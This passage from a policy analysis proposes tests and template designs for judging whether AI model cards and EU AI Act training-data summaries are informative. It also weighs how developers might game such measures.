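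Developers can game this test by arguing that the law does not cover them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found this argument in nine cards. One owner wrote that a model fell outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models because its training took fewer than 10²³ computing operations, but that threshold comes from non-binding guidelines. Researchers should therefore decide for themselves which models a duty covers.

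### What would support or refute the pessimistic forecast

| Test | Supports the forecast | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Required sections on risky subjects are no more specific than voluntary ones | They are clearly more specific |
| Matching | Readers do no better than chance | Readers beat chance with the giveaways removed |
| Information gain | Readers score badly with either card | Readers learn several new facts about data or limitations |
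| Audit | There are few claims to check, or many are false | There are many claims to check, and 45 random checks find no errors |
| Timing | Blanks become generic or false answers | Blanks become specific, accurate answers |

The timing test should count the most, because the other tests can show that a document is empty but not that a disclosure duty made it empty. Researchers would have to combine it with an audit, because a false answer looks specific until someone checks it.

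They should also decide what counts as failure before they see any results, as Ben-Shahar and Chilton did with their privacy experiment. A reasonable rule would count the forecast as right if fewer than a quarter of the blanks that disappear become specific and accurate answers, and wrong if more than half do. In the invented table, two points out of 25, or 8%, became specific, so the forecast would be right even if all those answers were accurate.

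Results will probably differ between fields. If answers about test results become specific while answers about training data stay generic, averaging the two would hide the pattern described in the second prediction.

### Templates that make evasion visible

Regulators could make all these tests easier by changing the forms. The EU's training-data template allows a lot of prose, and Blankvoort and colleagues found that this made the completed summaries harder to score consistently. They recommended more structured questions and clearer guidance on what belongs in each field.

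Numeric fields and fixed options keep out boilerplate, as the bank privacy forms showed. In *Compliance Cards*, Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) designed separate cards for an AI project, its datasets and its models. Ideally, every field would have a fixed value such as yes or no, so that a program could apply the AI Act's rules to all the cards at once and predict whether the project complies. But the program cannot check whether the answers are true, and a bare "yes" to a question about checking data for bias is less informative than one good sentence. Marino and colleagues also suggest that a language model could fill in the cards from other documents, but it would then have to turn any vague source text into a definite yes or no. Linking each answer to its supporting evidence would help with both problems.

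An empty field is ambiguous, because the developer may have forgotten it, refused to answer or had nothing to report. Blankvoort and colleagues advise developers to say so when a field does not apply or they lack the information. A template could go further and require a reason from a short list, such as "never recorded", "trade secret" or "does not apply". Developers might then tick "trade secret" everywhere, but a regulator could count how often they did so and ask why they withheld information that other companies publish.

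A list of changes since the last version would save readers from comparing the documents themselves. In OpenAI's second EU form, a compulsory list would have drawn attention to the unexplained new date for the start of web crawling, and to everything that stayed the same. Blankvoort and colleagues want the template to include fields for a version, a publication date and a link to earlier versions, and suggest a central EU website for all the summaries. If that website kept the old versions, developers could not replace them unnoticed.

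Structured records are especially useful for test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that stores each score with the exact test, the settings and the organisation that reported it. For instance, a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" can be traced to a particular test called MATH-500. Where information is missing, the tool shows a warning such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented".

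Those warnings would appear on nearly every result. The tool covers about 102,000 reported scores, mostly voluntary. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and test. In those pairs, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' had none. The developers' figure may be too low, because software gathered much of the data and may have missed settings that a developer published elsewhere. When Reuel and colleagues compared 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 52% differed by more than their 5% threshold, and without the settings a reader often can't tell why.

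Like other completeness scores, this one shows only whether a field is filled, but it isn't turned into a grade or ranking, so developers have less reason to try to raise it.

### The objection that firms will write to any measure

Firms adapt to whatever regulators count, so any published test could produce documents that pass it but are no more useful. Colleges that filled in every box of their crime reports did much the same. Automation could make this worse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face could automatically check whether a model needs AI Act documentation, prompt the developer to add it, and perhaps offer a language model to help write it. If the check only confirmed that text was there, the system could fill thousands of model cards with empty statements in a day.

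The objection is strongest against the wording test, which a developer can pass by rephrasing the card and adding a few harmless dates. It is much weaker against a random audit. A developer that doesn't know which claims the auditor will check can protect itself by making accurate claims or by making very few, and counting the checkable claims reveals the second tactic. Secret questions are similarly hard to game, because the surest way to prepare for them is to write an informative card.

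Using the tests together also makes evasion harder. A developer that rephrases its answers can hide shared wording but adds no facts. One that invents facts raises its specificity score but exposes itself to an audit and, in some cases, to the heavier penalties for false statements. A regulator should therefore not punish vague answers until it can check at least some specific ones.

Developers wrote the model cards and summaries now online before anyone was scoring them for boilerplate, so they can't have designed those documents to beat such a score. Archived copies would give researchers a baseline even if developers wrote every later document with the tests in mind.
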